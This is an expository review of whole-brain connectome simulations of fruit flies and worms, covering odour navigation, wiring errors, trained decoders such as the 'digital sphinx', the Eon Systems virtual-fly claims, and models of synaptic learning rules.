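For pathways leading to a single identified neuron, whether the pathway worked depended mostly on how much of that neuron's input it supplied. Pathways that supplied at least 2% worked at some level of stimulation. The giant fibre's link to the jump muscle supplied 0.5% and did not work, and neither did seven pathways that supplied 0.03% or less. Minnick and colleagues note that the 2% boundary is specific to this model and its synaptic weight.

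A target counted as activated if it fired as little as 0.1 spikes a second above the control. MN9 fired at 1.9 spikes a second when the sugar neurons fired at 200, compared with about 93 in the original brain model under the same stimulation. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran a version of the new connectome with 41.8 million synapses, compared with 35.7 million in Minnick's, and got about half the original response. A weight chosen for one fly's map evidently does not work reliably for another's, and how the synapses were detected also matters.

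### Finding an odour

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics model of the fly's body. They trained nothing, whereas many hobbyist fly demonstrations use training. Two fixed rules connect the network to the body. One converts odours and approaching objects into firing rates for sensory neurons, and the other uses the firing of the leg motor neurons to set how far each leg swings. The body model supplies the stepping rhythm.

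The output rule also handles turning, using signals from the mushroom body, a region that learns which smells to approach. Some of its output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance. The rule subtracts avoidance spikes from approach spikes and divides by a constant to get a single number, the valence v. If v is positive, the rule multiplies the strides on the side with the stronger odour by

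1 − 0.8·|e|·v

where e runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the difference in odour between left and right. Shorter strides on one side turn the fly towards that side. The intact network had a valence of 1.41, so with |e| at 0.5 the strides on the odour side shrink to 44% of normal. The rewired network had a valence of 0.11, and its strides shrink only to 96%.

Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas that held 32 odour sources, some of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with rewired networks. In another control, Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful runs, turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start and replayed the commands with the senses disconnected. These flies reached 2% of the sources, while flies that started at the same angle with working senses reached 94%.

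The difference between 95% and 18% is weaker evidence that the real wiring can navigate than it looks, because the rule receives e directly from the arena and the network does not have to work out where the odour is. The network supplies only v to the odour rule, and v hardly varied. In each of the 180 runs with real wiring, the mushroom body's average output was between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step. The constant in the formula also came from the intact network's activity, so the scale suited the real wiring from the start. When Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44 in a smaller arena, rewired flies reached 2.55 of three sources on average, and flies with no working mushroom body reached all three. They acknowledge that this does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

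Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same pattern with a lower score. Flies reached 22.8 of 32 sources with real wiring and 6.2 with shuffled wiring. With the odour rule switched off, flies with real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the valence fixed at 1, the real network reached 23.5 sources, the shuffled network 22.9, and a network without its mushroom body 24.8. In the male connectome, where Muñoz Arias scaled the valence separately for each network, flies with shuffled wiring did better than flies with real wiring.

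The navigation result shows that the real wiring carries a strong signal from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output and that rewiring destroys this signal. It is not evidence that the connectome contains a working navigation circuit. The replay control shows that steering needs sensory feedback, but the hand-written rule needs that feedback no matter which network is attached.

### Where the wiring diagram misled the model

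The giant fibre is a large neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off. In the model, approaching objects activated it, but it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump muscle. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons across both sides of the body. In living flies, gap junctions carry much of the signal, but they are not visible in the images used to build the connectome. Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection on each side to represent the gap junction. At a strength of 104 synapses, the motor neuron sometimes fired. At 208, it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre, as expected if it takes about 160 synapses to trigger a single spike.

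Another error involved the APL, a pair of large neurons that inhibit the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that represent odours. The software predicted that the APL releases acetylcholine, so in the model it excited the Kenyon cells through 22,926 synapses. The software gave the wrong sign for only 4.5% of the 60,448 neurons whose transmitter biologists have verified. Even a low error rate can still matter, though, when one of the errors reverses the main source of inhibition in a brain region.

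In living flies, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. In the model, 68% did, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for two different odours. The activity also continued after the odour had gone. Correcting the sign of the APL neuron only reduced the share of responding cells to 42%. The main cause of the excess activity was a group of 105 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. In the fly, much of their excitation passes through electrical synapses and inhibition is stronger overall, but the model treats each of their chemical synapses as fully excitatory, which creates a self-sustaining loop of activity.

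Minnick and colleagues repaired the odour code by multiplying the strength of this group's output by 0.15, which left about 6% of Kenyon cells active. They tried eight values and, by a rule fixed in advance, chose the largest that gave a realistic share of active cells and enough difference between odours. This counts as fitting, although they fitted only one number to a known target. The navigation tests used the network without this repair. The simulated flies that found 95% of the sources therefore had networks that barely distinguished one odour from another, which is further evidence that their navigation came from the hand-written rule.

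Other modellers had the same problem. Muñoz Arias removed much of this group's output. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) reports that the corresponding neurons in the earlier FlyWire connectome made the responses to all odours nearly identical. Asis reversed the sign of 44 of these neurons. This left too few Kenyon cells active, so Asis then made the connections into the Kenyon cells eight times stronger. The fault appears in connectomes from two different animals, so it is unlikely to be a mapping error in one of them. The three repairs are quite different, and the wiring diagram does not show which is closest to the truth.

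The steering neurons failed in another way. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side, so the fly turns towards that side. It does this by lowering existing activity, which is impossible in a network that starts silent. In the model, stimulating DNa02 raised leg activity on its side, and the body turned away from that side. DNa02 and PFL3 passed their tests only because the criterion was higher leg activity on the stimulated side. Five of the 15 pathways passed when judged by the direction in which the body would turn.

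Adding weak random input to every neuron improved the steering result. DNa02 then lowered the activity on its own side, as it does in the animal, though by slightly too little to meet the criterion set in advance. But the same input weakened the sugar response until it no longer passed. Real brains always have background activity, so some of the model's successes may depend on leaving it out.

### Turning approach into avoidance

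Minnick and colleagues also let one class of synapse change. In real flies, dopamine released during punishment weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto neurons that promote approach. The model copies this with a rule that weakens a synapse when its Kenyon cell has been active within roughly the last fifth of a second, its output neuron is firing and a punishment signal is on. The experimenters supply the punishment signal and choose which synapses it can affect.

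After training, the approach neurons' activity fell from 103 to 37 spikes per step, while the avoidance neurons' activity hardly changed. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. A negative valence makes the turning rule steer away from the odour, and none of the 20 flies that had previously reached the source reached it again.

But in the unmodified network, punishment without any odour had almost the same effect. Most Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the rule weakened their synapses whether or not an odour was present. After the repair to the antennal lobe, flies punished without the odour still approached it, while those punished during the odour avoided it. The flies had learned a real association, but only after a correction that could not be derived from the wiring diagram. The result also depended on how the modellers read the output. When they based the valence on the total activity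 of the output neurons, all 20 trained flies still went to the odour source.

### When wiring is enough

Muñoz Arias ran both the female and the male connectome in simulated bodies and labelled every part that an engineer had added. In both, sugar made the proboscis extend, and the leg circuits resisted a push on a joint. Neither network could make its body stand, walk on six coordinated legs or stay stable in flight. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be a poor substitute for synaptic strengths, that the missing gap junctions and neuromodulators may be needed for coordination, or that the simulated body differs too much from a fly's.

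The models' successes can be narrow even within feeding. The signal from sugar on the proboscis reaches the motor neuron MN9 in two synaptic steps, and the models reproduce the response. Flies also extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, but that signal needs three or four steps, and its three-step excitation is 20 to 500 times weaker. It failed to produce the response in both of Muñoz Arias's networks, as it did in Minnick's. The fly must strengthen the signal in some way that synapse counts do not show.

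Short, strong pathways with known transmitters are therefore the best candidates for prediction from wiring, particularly for predicting whether a neuron responds rather than how much. Liu offers a more general test: vary the unmeasured properties and see whether the conclusion changes. In a model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, the real wiring was necessary under every method of choosing those properties. In a model of the mushroom body, the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons outperformed shuffled wiring under some methods, but did worse than shuffled wiring when Liu allowed only values consistent with recordings from living flies. At the mix of active Kenyon cells that those recordings suggest, the model with real wiring failed to learn.

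In Muñoz Arias's controls, shuffling the synapse counts stopped the feeding response, but shuffling connections among neurons of the same type did not. The response therefore does not depend on which cells of a type are connected, and any fly with the usual wiring between types would probably show it. A person's memories and character may well depend on differences between cells of the same type. If so, a method for copying individuals could pass the fly feeding tests and still lose much of what makes one person different from another.

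## How a realistic virtual animal can come from the wrong brain

The simulated flies of Minnick and colleagues found odours mainly because a hand-written rule turned them towards the stronger smell. Other virtual animals rely on rules a computer learned by trial and error. A learned rule can produce so much of the behaviour that the modellers' choice of brain hardly matters.

### From motor neurons to movement

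An animal's senses, nervous system, muscles and surroundings form a closed loop, but a connectome covers only the nervous system. The modeller therefore has to supply how hard a muscle pulls when its motor neuron fires and how strongly a bent knee excites a sensory neuron.

A decoder is a rule that converts motor neuron activity into movement. BAAIWorm uses simplified muscles as its decoder, and Minnick and colleagues used a fixed formula. Another option is to train an artificial neural network by reinforcement learning. The network tries out movements, receives a score for each, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring movements more likely. If the score measures how closely the virtual joints follow those of a filmed fly, training favours any parameters that produce a close match, whether or not the neurons inside the model behave like a fly's.

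A decoder needs very little from the brain to produce a rhythmic movement such as walking. Suppose the activity of two model neurons follows sin ωt and cos ωt, where t is time and ω sets the speed of the rhythm. A weighted sum of the two can delay the rhythm by any angle φ:

sin(ωt − φ) = cos φ · sin ωt − sin φ · cos ωt

A walking fly often swings three legs forward while it stands on the other three, so the two groups are half a cycle apart. Weights of 1 and 0 on the two neurons give the rhythm for one group, and −1 and 0 give it for the other. A joint that lags the first group by a quarter of a cycle needs 0 and −1. Real joints follow more complicated curves, but an artificial network with several layers can produce those from simple rhythms too. The two neurons could come from a fly or a worm, or be invented.

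### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic virtual animal can come from the wrong brain by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The model has all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with the strength of each connection based on synapse counts and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) based on neurotransmitters. The body is a physics simulation with 42 motors that turn the joints of the fly's six legs. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.

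Brunton and colleagues fed a random mixture of the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron detects in a real worm, so a smell neuron might receive the angle of a fly's knee. A decoder compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and expanded these into commands for the 42 motors. They trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make it reproduce the three-dimensional joint movements of real walking flies. The worm's synapses and the random sensory connections stayed fixed.

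The virtual fly learned to walk. Its joint angles closely followed those of real flies, and its legs moved in the right order. The evidence is a video and some example traces of joint angles, with no overall measure of error. Still, the result is striking because a worm has no legs, and the motor neurons for a fly's legs alone outnumber all the neurons in a worm. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless" and say nothing can be learned from it about either animal.

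They ran no controls. They wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, since all the learning takes place in the decoder, but they did not try one. The journal eLife, which publishes reviewers' reports alongside its papers, rated the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid". One reviewer asked for comparisons in which a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or a simpler source of activity replaced the worm's brain. The same reviewer wanted the warning to cover any trained model with many parameters, however it is trained, and pointed out that imitating walking may be an easy task.

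The other two reviewers questioned whether the model is meaningless. A worm crawls by bending rhythmically, so its wiring may contain circuits that are good at producing rhythms, and the decoder may have used them. Another possible source of the rhythm, according to the paper, is the stepping legs, which sent cyclic signals back into the worm's neurons. Only the missing controls could settle this. The main conclusion holds either way, because one example is enough to prove that realistic walking can come from a model with the wrong brain. One reviewer also suspected that behaviours without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to produce with a worm's connectome, so the example may not extend to everything an animal does.

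### Random networks as a comparison

A large body of work already tests whether a trained output can make use of almost any network. In reservoir computing, engineers feed a signal into a fixed network, the reservoir, and train only a simple readout of its activity. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, use the worm's wiring as a reservoir. At each step the activity x of its 297 neurons becomes

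x(t+1) = (1 − α) x(t) + α tanh(W x(t) + s W_in u(t) + b)

and the output is y(t) = W_out x(t). Here u is the input, s its strength, W_in a set of random input weights, b a constant for each neuron, and W the matrix of connections. The leak rate α sets how quickly old activity fades. Training changes only W_out.

One common test of a reservoir's memory feeds it a stream of random numbers and has the readout recover the number from one step ago, two steps ago and so on, up to 30. The score is the sum of the squared correlations between the recovered and true numbers at each delay, so a network that recalled the last five numbers perfectly and nothing earlier would score 5. The conference poster *Random and biological network connectivity for reservoir computing: Random Reservoirs Rule! (at Remembering)* compared random networks with biological ones, including worm connectomes, and found that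 the random networks remembered best.

Churchland and colleagues (September 2026) altered the worm's connections, signs and weights in various ways and tested each version under 96 combinations of settings, such as leak rate and input strength. They reported a trade-off in which versions with higher scores tended to be more sensitive to the settings. The worm's own wiring was comparatively insensitive to them. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network* (2026) likewise found that biological connectomes cope well with lost neurons and changed parameters.

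Part of the difference between real and shuffled wiring may come from rescaling. Before a test, engineers routinely rescale the matrix W so that its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly activity feeds back into the network, has a chosen value. If the worm's matrix starts with a spectral radius of 20 and a shuffled copy starts with 10, rescaling both to 0.95 leaves the copy's connections with twice as large a share of their original strength as the worm's. The copy might then score higher because of its stronger connections rather than its wiring. Churchland and colleagues found that the trade-off closely followed the spectral radius before rescaling.

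When a real connectome outperforms a shuffled one, the result can be just as hard to interpret. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) used human connectomes, which map connections between brain regions rather than single neurons. The usual shuffle changes both which regions connect and which connections are strong. In 200 adults, the placement of strong connections explained between 28% and 75% of the real networks' advantage, depending on the type of shuffle. In 524 newborns, the wiring itself gave a clear advantage. But an artificial network built mostly from links between neighbours, with a few long-range ones, did as well or better once its size and connection strengths matched the brain's.

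These benchmarks are weak evidence of how faithful a worm model is. Worms did not evolve to memorise random numbers, and Churchland and colleagues sent the input to all 297 neurons, including those that drive muscles. A shuffled network could therefore beat the connectome on the memory test even if worm behaviour required the real wiring. The benchmarks do support the suspicion about the sphinx, since a trained readout can get useful results from many different networks.

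Even a test in which the brain controls a simulated body can favour shuffled wiring for the wrong reason. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated the evolution of foraging animals whose brains started from a simplified fly connectome or from shuffled versions of it. After 600 generations, the shuffled brains scored higher. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons went directly to the neurons that carry commands to the body. Shuffling raised this to almost 11%, which gave the animals a short route from smell to movement. When Park shuffled only the connections in between, the average difference nearly vanished. Adding such shortcuts to the real connectome improved its score in all ten repeats.

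### A trained fly that benefits from its wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that real wiring can matter in a trained model. Jin and colleagues kept the connections of the fly brain fixed and trained the parts around them: an encoder for the senses, a set of properties for each neuron, a shared rule for updating the neurons, and a decoder for the muscles. The model first imitated an artificial controller that could already walk, then improved through reinforcement learning. Three other networks were given the same training. The table shows the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, at 3 centimetres a second.

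| Network | Walking straight | Sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The fly connectome also learned faster than the others, which is good evidence that its wiring is a useful starting point for learning to steer. But the rewired connectome's error on the straight was only about two degrees larger, so someone who saw only that version walking might easily have attributed its walking to the fly's brain.

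Jin and colleagues also wrongly treated glutamate as excitatory in their model, the same error that disrupted feeding in the untrained brain model of Shiu and colleagues. The trained model still steered better than all its rivals, so accurate walking doesn't guarantee that a model's synapses have the right signs.

One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers could have recognised that the model was useless if they had not built it that way. Looking at the activity inside the network can help. Flies have an internal compass, in which the position of active neurons around a ring represents the direction the fly is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a pilot study of networks trained to hold a heading, some with real compass wiring and others with shuffled wiring. Over 40 steps, networks with 70% of their connections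 moved held the heading as well as networks with the real wiring did. But the activity formed a ring in the four successfully trained networks with real wiring, while none of the 12 shuffled networks passed the test for a ring.

Liu, by contrast, found that a model of the compass circuit needed its real wiring, so the result may depend on what training can change and how long the network must hold the heading. The internal check is still useful, but only where biologists know what the activity should look like, as they do for the fly's compass but not for most of its brain.

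### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The sphinx was partly a response to a claim by the startup Eon Systems to have uploaded a fly. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon wants to create "brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". In March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust settles on it, and then eats. He described it as the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal".

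Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a mixture of published brain models, trained controllers and hand-chosen settings. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon's project with earlier ones that relied on reinforcement learning "instead of actual brain data".

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
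| Brain | The model of Shiu and colleagues, wired from the connectome |
| Vision | The trained network of Lappalainen and colleagues, which barely affected behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints |
| Leg movements in walking | Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, already trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning and speed | Hand-chosen links from a few neurons to the controllers |
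| Start of grooming and feeding | Activity of neurons known to trigger these behaviours in real flies |

Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model and uses the activity of a few of its output neurons to adjust the body's controllers. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is apt because the connectome does not generate the walking.

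The connectome did contribute something, since signals from virtual dust and sugar travel through the fly's actual wiring to the neurons that start grooming and feeding. Shiu, who is on Eon's team, and colleagues had already tested both pathways against living flies. The sphinx is therefore only a partial rebuttal of Eon's work, which used a fly's connectome and neurons with known roles. The rebuttal applies mainly to the walking, the part that makes the video look most lifelike.

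The hand-chosen links can hide errors in steering, for example. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated the steering neuron DNa02 in their model, which includes the nerve cord, the body turned the wrong way. Eon's brain model has no nerve cord, and Eon's engineers decided how DNa02 should turn the body. A correct turn in the video is therefore not evidence that the wiring between DNa02 and the legs would produce one.

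In The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), several researchers objected to the claim. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. His criticism is a little too harsh, since the model includes rough estimates of both.

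Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, asked for the virtual fly's behaviour to be compared with a real fly's on clearly defined measures. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but neither Bates nor the article's author could find out what that meant. The figure may come from Shiu and colleagues, who reported that 91% of their model's testable predictions were correct. If so, it applies to a brain model without a body, tested mostly on feeding and grooming circuits, and does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

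Andregg stood by the claim but told The Verge that the model "isn't a perfect replica of a fly" and that uploading comes in degrees. The idea of degrees is reasonable, but "a real uploaded animal" does not tell the public which degree Eon has reached. Some supporters of brain emulation were also critical. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*). Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warned of "science by press release".

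Eon's technical account is more careful than its executives' posts. It states that internal states, learning and hormones are largely missing, and that the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. But it reports no run with a shuffled brain or with the brain disconnected, either of which would have helped show how much of the behaviour in the video depended on the connectome.

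The same confusion could be much more serious with an emulated person. If engineers connected an inaccurate brain model to a speech system trained on recordings of someone trustworthy, anyone who relied on the result to oversee AI would in practice be relying on the speech system.

### Flies that play video games

The online demonstrations of September 2026 used the new map of the male fly. In one, a software engineer at Coinbase trained a network based on the map to play the shooting game Doom. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) reports that each frame stimulated the model's sensory neurons. In other demonstrations, the model played Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, a game in which the player cuts flying blocks in time to music.

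The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration told viewers that the model was overtrained on a single track and could not play others. Mineault adds that it makes little use of visual input. Because the blocks in a track always arrive in the same order, a memorised series of movements is enough to do well, so the video can look like skilled play even if the network barely responds to the blocks. Testing the model on an unfamiliar track or with a blank screen would quickly show whether it was relying on memorised movements.

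Some of the other projects trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, and some used training to adjust the connectome model itself. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in these cases. That is a fair judgment of what the videos prove about flies, but a project could still show that the connectome helps by training a rewired copy for just as long and comparing the two.

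### Questions to ask about a virtual animal

- Which parts did the builders train or write by hand, and what data did they use? The sphinx's walk came from recordings of flies.
- Does a shuffled or random network do as well after the same amount of training? If it does better, did the shuffling create shortcuts that the animal lacks?
- What happens when the senses are disconnected, or when the model faces a situation that was not in its training?
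- Do identified neurons in the model behave like the same neurons in the animal, and does silencing them have the same effect?
- If the builders quote an accuracy figure, which behaviour did they measure, and what would a much simpler model have scored?

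## Learning and change over hours and years

Nearly all the models described so far have frozen weights, meaning that their synapses keep the same strengths however long the model runs. Nothing that happens to the virtual animal has a lasting effect on its nervous system. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) acknowledges that its virtual fly has no plasticity rules and "cannot form long-term memories atm".

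A frozen model still has some memory, because activity can circulate among its neurons for a while after a stimulus ends, but the information is lost once that activity changes. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer. A frozen copy of a person could perhaps judge a short document, and its operators could then restart it from the original scan for the next one. But someone who oversees an AI project for months has to remember what the system did last week, learn how its successor works, and sometimes change their mind about both.

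*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* requires that an uploaded animal can be simulated indefinitely and responds to new situations as the original would have. It compares coarser models to weather forecasts, which are useful for next week but fail further ahead because their approximations are too rough. Adding learning to a model with frozen weights lets it change with experience, but the new learning rules may be slightly wrong.

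### From milliseconds to weeks

A brain changes on several timescales at once, and the slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry. The table follows the memo's division.

| Process | Timescale | What sets it | How well modellers can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Milliseconds | Ion channels, and the weights and signs of synapses | Well-tested equations, but unknown values for most cells |
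| Short-term synaptic change | Tenths of a second to seconds | The supply of neurotransmitter ready for release, and calcium left over from recent spikes | Standard equations exist, but most whole-brain models omit them |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | Minutes to hours | The timing of activity in both cells, neuromodulators such as dopamine, enzymes and new proteins | Rules fit particular laboratory experiments, but may not hold for natural activity |
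| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Gene activity and the production of proteins | Poorly |

A synapse that carries ten spikes in quick succession may run low on neurotransmitter, so the tenth has less effect than the first. The supply recovers within seconds. Longer-lasting changes often depend on which cell fires first. At many synapses, the connection strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. According to the memo, researchers worked out how the change in strength varies with this timing for individual types of synapse, using only about 100 recordings for each. The resulting curves leave out drugs, hormones, stress and sleep, although all of these affect what an animal remembers.

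### What worms learn

C. elegans learns to avoid smells that came with harm and becomes more attracted to smells that came with food. Sanders and Cohen (2012), in *Understanding plasticity of chemotaxis in C. elegans*, point out that experience can even reverse the worm's response to a chemical from approach to avoidance, and they present an early computational model of this kind of learning.

Worms also habituate, responding less to a repeated stimulus while still responding to new ones. *Short-term sensory memory mediates adaptation, habituation, and a paradoxical neural-behavioral transformation* combines experiments on smell with a mathematical model. In the model, the sensory system represents the current stimulus and, more slowly, the recent history of stimuli. Depending on how the two combine, the worm may habituate, keep responding as before, or start to avoid a smell that first attracted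 it. A modeller might capture some of this by giving the sensory neurons a slowly decaying variable, without changing any synapse.

Other memories last longer. Worms remember the salt concentration in which they grew up and later prefer it. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (Hironaka and Sumi, 2025) reproduced this preference with a deliberately minimal circuit. It built on experiments in which the salt-sensing neuron ASER changed its baseline glutamate release with the surrounding salt concentration.

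These are models of small circuits, each built to explain one kind of memory. No simulation of the whole worm appears to reproduce any of these kinds of memory. BAAIWorm's weights are fixed, and Zanichelli and colleagues list learning among OpenWorm's future goals.

### A learning rule in a model of the fly brain

Fly models have got further. Asis started from the whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues and let one class of synapse change, the connections from Kenyon cells, which represent odours, to the mushroom body's output neurons. After each trial that pairs an odour with punishment, the weight w of a connection onto an approach-promoting neuron changes in two steps:

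w → w − η·e·d·w₀

w → w + λ(w₀ − w)

Here w₀ is the original weight, e is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, and d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons that signal punishment. The constant η, 0.000005, sets how fast the fly learns, and λ, 0.01, sets how fast the weight recovers. The weight cannot fall below a tenth of w₀.

If the Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, η·e·d is 0.01. The first trial therefore removes 1% of the original weight, and the recovery step restores a hundredth of that loss. After 30 trials the connection has lost about 26% of its weight, falling from, say, 2.75 millivolts to about 2.04. If 30 trials then pass with no odour and no punishment, the loss shrinks to about 19%. A Kenyon cell that stays silent during the odour has an e of zero, so its connections do not change, and the fly learns about this odour without learning about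 others.

The model's forgetting therefore depends entirely on λ. With a λ of 0.02, the fly would keep 55% of the change after 30 trials of rest, compared with 74% at the original value. After 100 trials it would keep 13%, compared with 37%. The value of λ does not come from the wiring diagram, and Asis accepts that the 74% figure is a check on the code, not evidence about real flies.

The rule produced memories specific to one odour. Thirty trials reduced the approach neurons' response to the punished odour from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, and changed their response to other odours only a little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained copy did, and kept 88% of the change in its response to the first. But whether new learning harmed the old memory depended on how Asis treated weak connections. In the standard version, which drops connections of fewer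 than five synapses, learning the second odour weakened the first memory 2.3 times as much as an equal period of rest did. In a version that kept the weak connections, it weakened the first memory only 0.67 times as much as rest did. Asis ran each version once for this comparison.

Asis also tried a timing rule, in which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens the synapse. A simulated fly body then went through four cycles of lessons, with punishment after the odour in one half of each cycle and before it in the other. Under both rules, the first lesson slowed the fly's walk towards the odour from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2. Under the timing rule, reversing the order restored the speed to at least 2.07 every time. Under the rule that only weakens synapses, the speed recovered to 0.95 after the first reversal and never exceeded 0.32 after the later ones.

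Anyone who tested only the first lesson would have thought the two models equally good. The whole sequence took less than four minutes of simulated time. Two versions of an emulated person might take far longer to diverge, and the people relying on them would not know in advance which experience would cause the divergence.

The effect of an error in the learning rate depends less on its size than on where in the range of values it falls. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation of an embodied fly that learned to avoid an odour, all 20 trained flies reached the odour at a learning rate of 0.00001, and none did at 0.00003. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.08, a factor of 800, hardly changed the result, because the neurons that punishment could affect were already almost silent.

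Both models also keep nearly everything else fixed. Minnick and colleagues let only 8,377 of their 11.75 million connections change, or 0.07%, and both they and Asis supplied the punishment signal from outside the network. The models still improve on the worm simulations, because a whole simulated animal changes its behaviour through experience. But their learning ranks near the bottom of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, which runs from seconds through days to years.

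### The measurement problem

To find the rule that governs how a synapse changes, researchers would ideally measure the synapse before and after the animal learns something. But electron microscopy and expansion microscopy, the methods that show wiring in full detail, need dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse at only one moment. They can follow some synapses in a living animal for weeks with light microscopes, but not in enough detail to see the complete wiring or the molecules that determine a synapse's strength.

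One alternative is to train some animals, leave others untrained, and compare scans of the two groups, much as Kaufman proposed for worms. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same sex and age. In Asis's model, 30 lessons almost abolished the approach neurons' response to an odour while weakening the changeable connections by only 2% on average. A change that small would be hard to find among such large individual differences, and a synapse can weaken without disappearing from the wiring diagram.

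The memo considers three other sources of data:

- Researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them and read out their molecules. Each neuron would show only one moment, and neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a brain.
- They could simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A recent simulation of one signalling pathway, in one of the tiny bumps on a dendrite where synapses form, needed about 2,400 hours on a single processor core to cover ten seconds. At that rate an hour would take almost a century, though many cores could share the work.
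- They could infer the rules from recordings of whole brain regions. The memo is very sceptical of this, because many different rules could produce the same averages.

More detailed recordings make the third approach more promising. *Model based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* presents a method that treats the rule as an unknown function and adjusts it until a simulated network matches an animal's neural activity or behaviour throughout learning. In simulations, it recovered rules the researchers already knew. Data from a single lesson may not be enough to identify a rule, however. Such data could not have distinguished the two rules that Asis compared, but data from a reversed lesson could.

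Kording and colleagues propose a "compiler" meant to predict a synapse's properties, including its plasticity, from its molecules. Their proposed tests for single synapses cover short-term plasticity but do not mention the slower kinds. According to the memo, nobody has yet tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types.

### Whether slightly wrong rules would change a person

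An emulated person would therefore probably start with learning rules that are only approximately right. The memo argues that such a person would remain coherent but gradually drift away from the original, much as people change during a long course of a drug. Friends would recognise them, but their learning, emotional control and personality would have changed. The memo adds that wrong rules might also push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach.

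The memo cites four kinds of evidence. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects people's style of thinking. Lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last. It contrasts this sensitivity with the robustness of neurons' moment-to-moment firing, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

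The examples show that small chemical changes can affect mood and memory, but they are weaker evidence that learning rules are fragile while firing is robust. Benzodiazepines impair memory by strengthening inhibition at synapses, which changes how neurons fire. SSRIs and COMT act on neuromodulators, which influence both firing and learning. None of the four cases changes only a learning rule. The benzodiazepine case also suggests that an emulation with perfect learning rules could still form poor memories if its inhibition were slightly too strong.

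The COMT example also suggests that some errors would be harmless. Both versions of the enzyme are common among healthy people, so an error of that size might leave an emulated person well within the normal human range. According to the memo, most differences between individuals probably lie in their wiring rather than their learning rules. If that is right, combining a person's own wiring with typical human learning rules might be close enough. But researchers don't know the typical rules either, and an error in them could be much larger than the difference between two versions of one enzyme.

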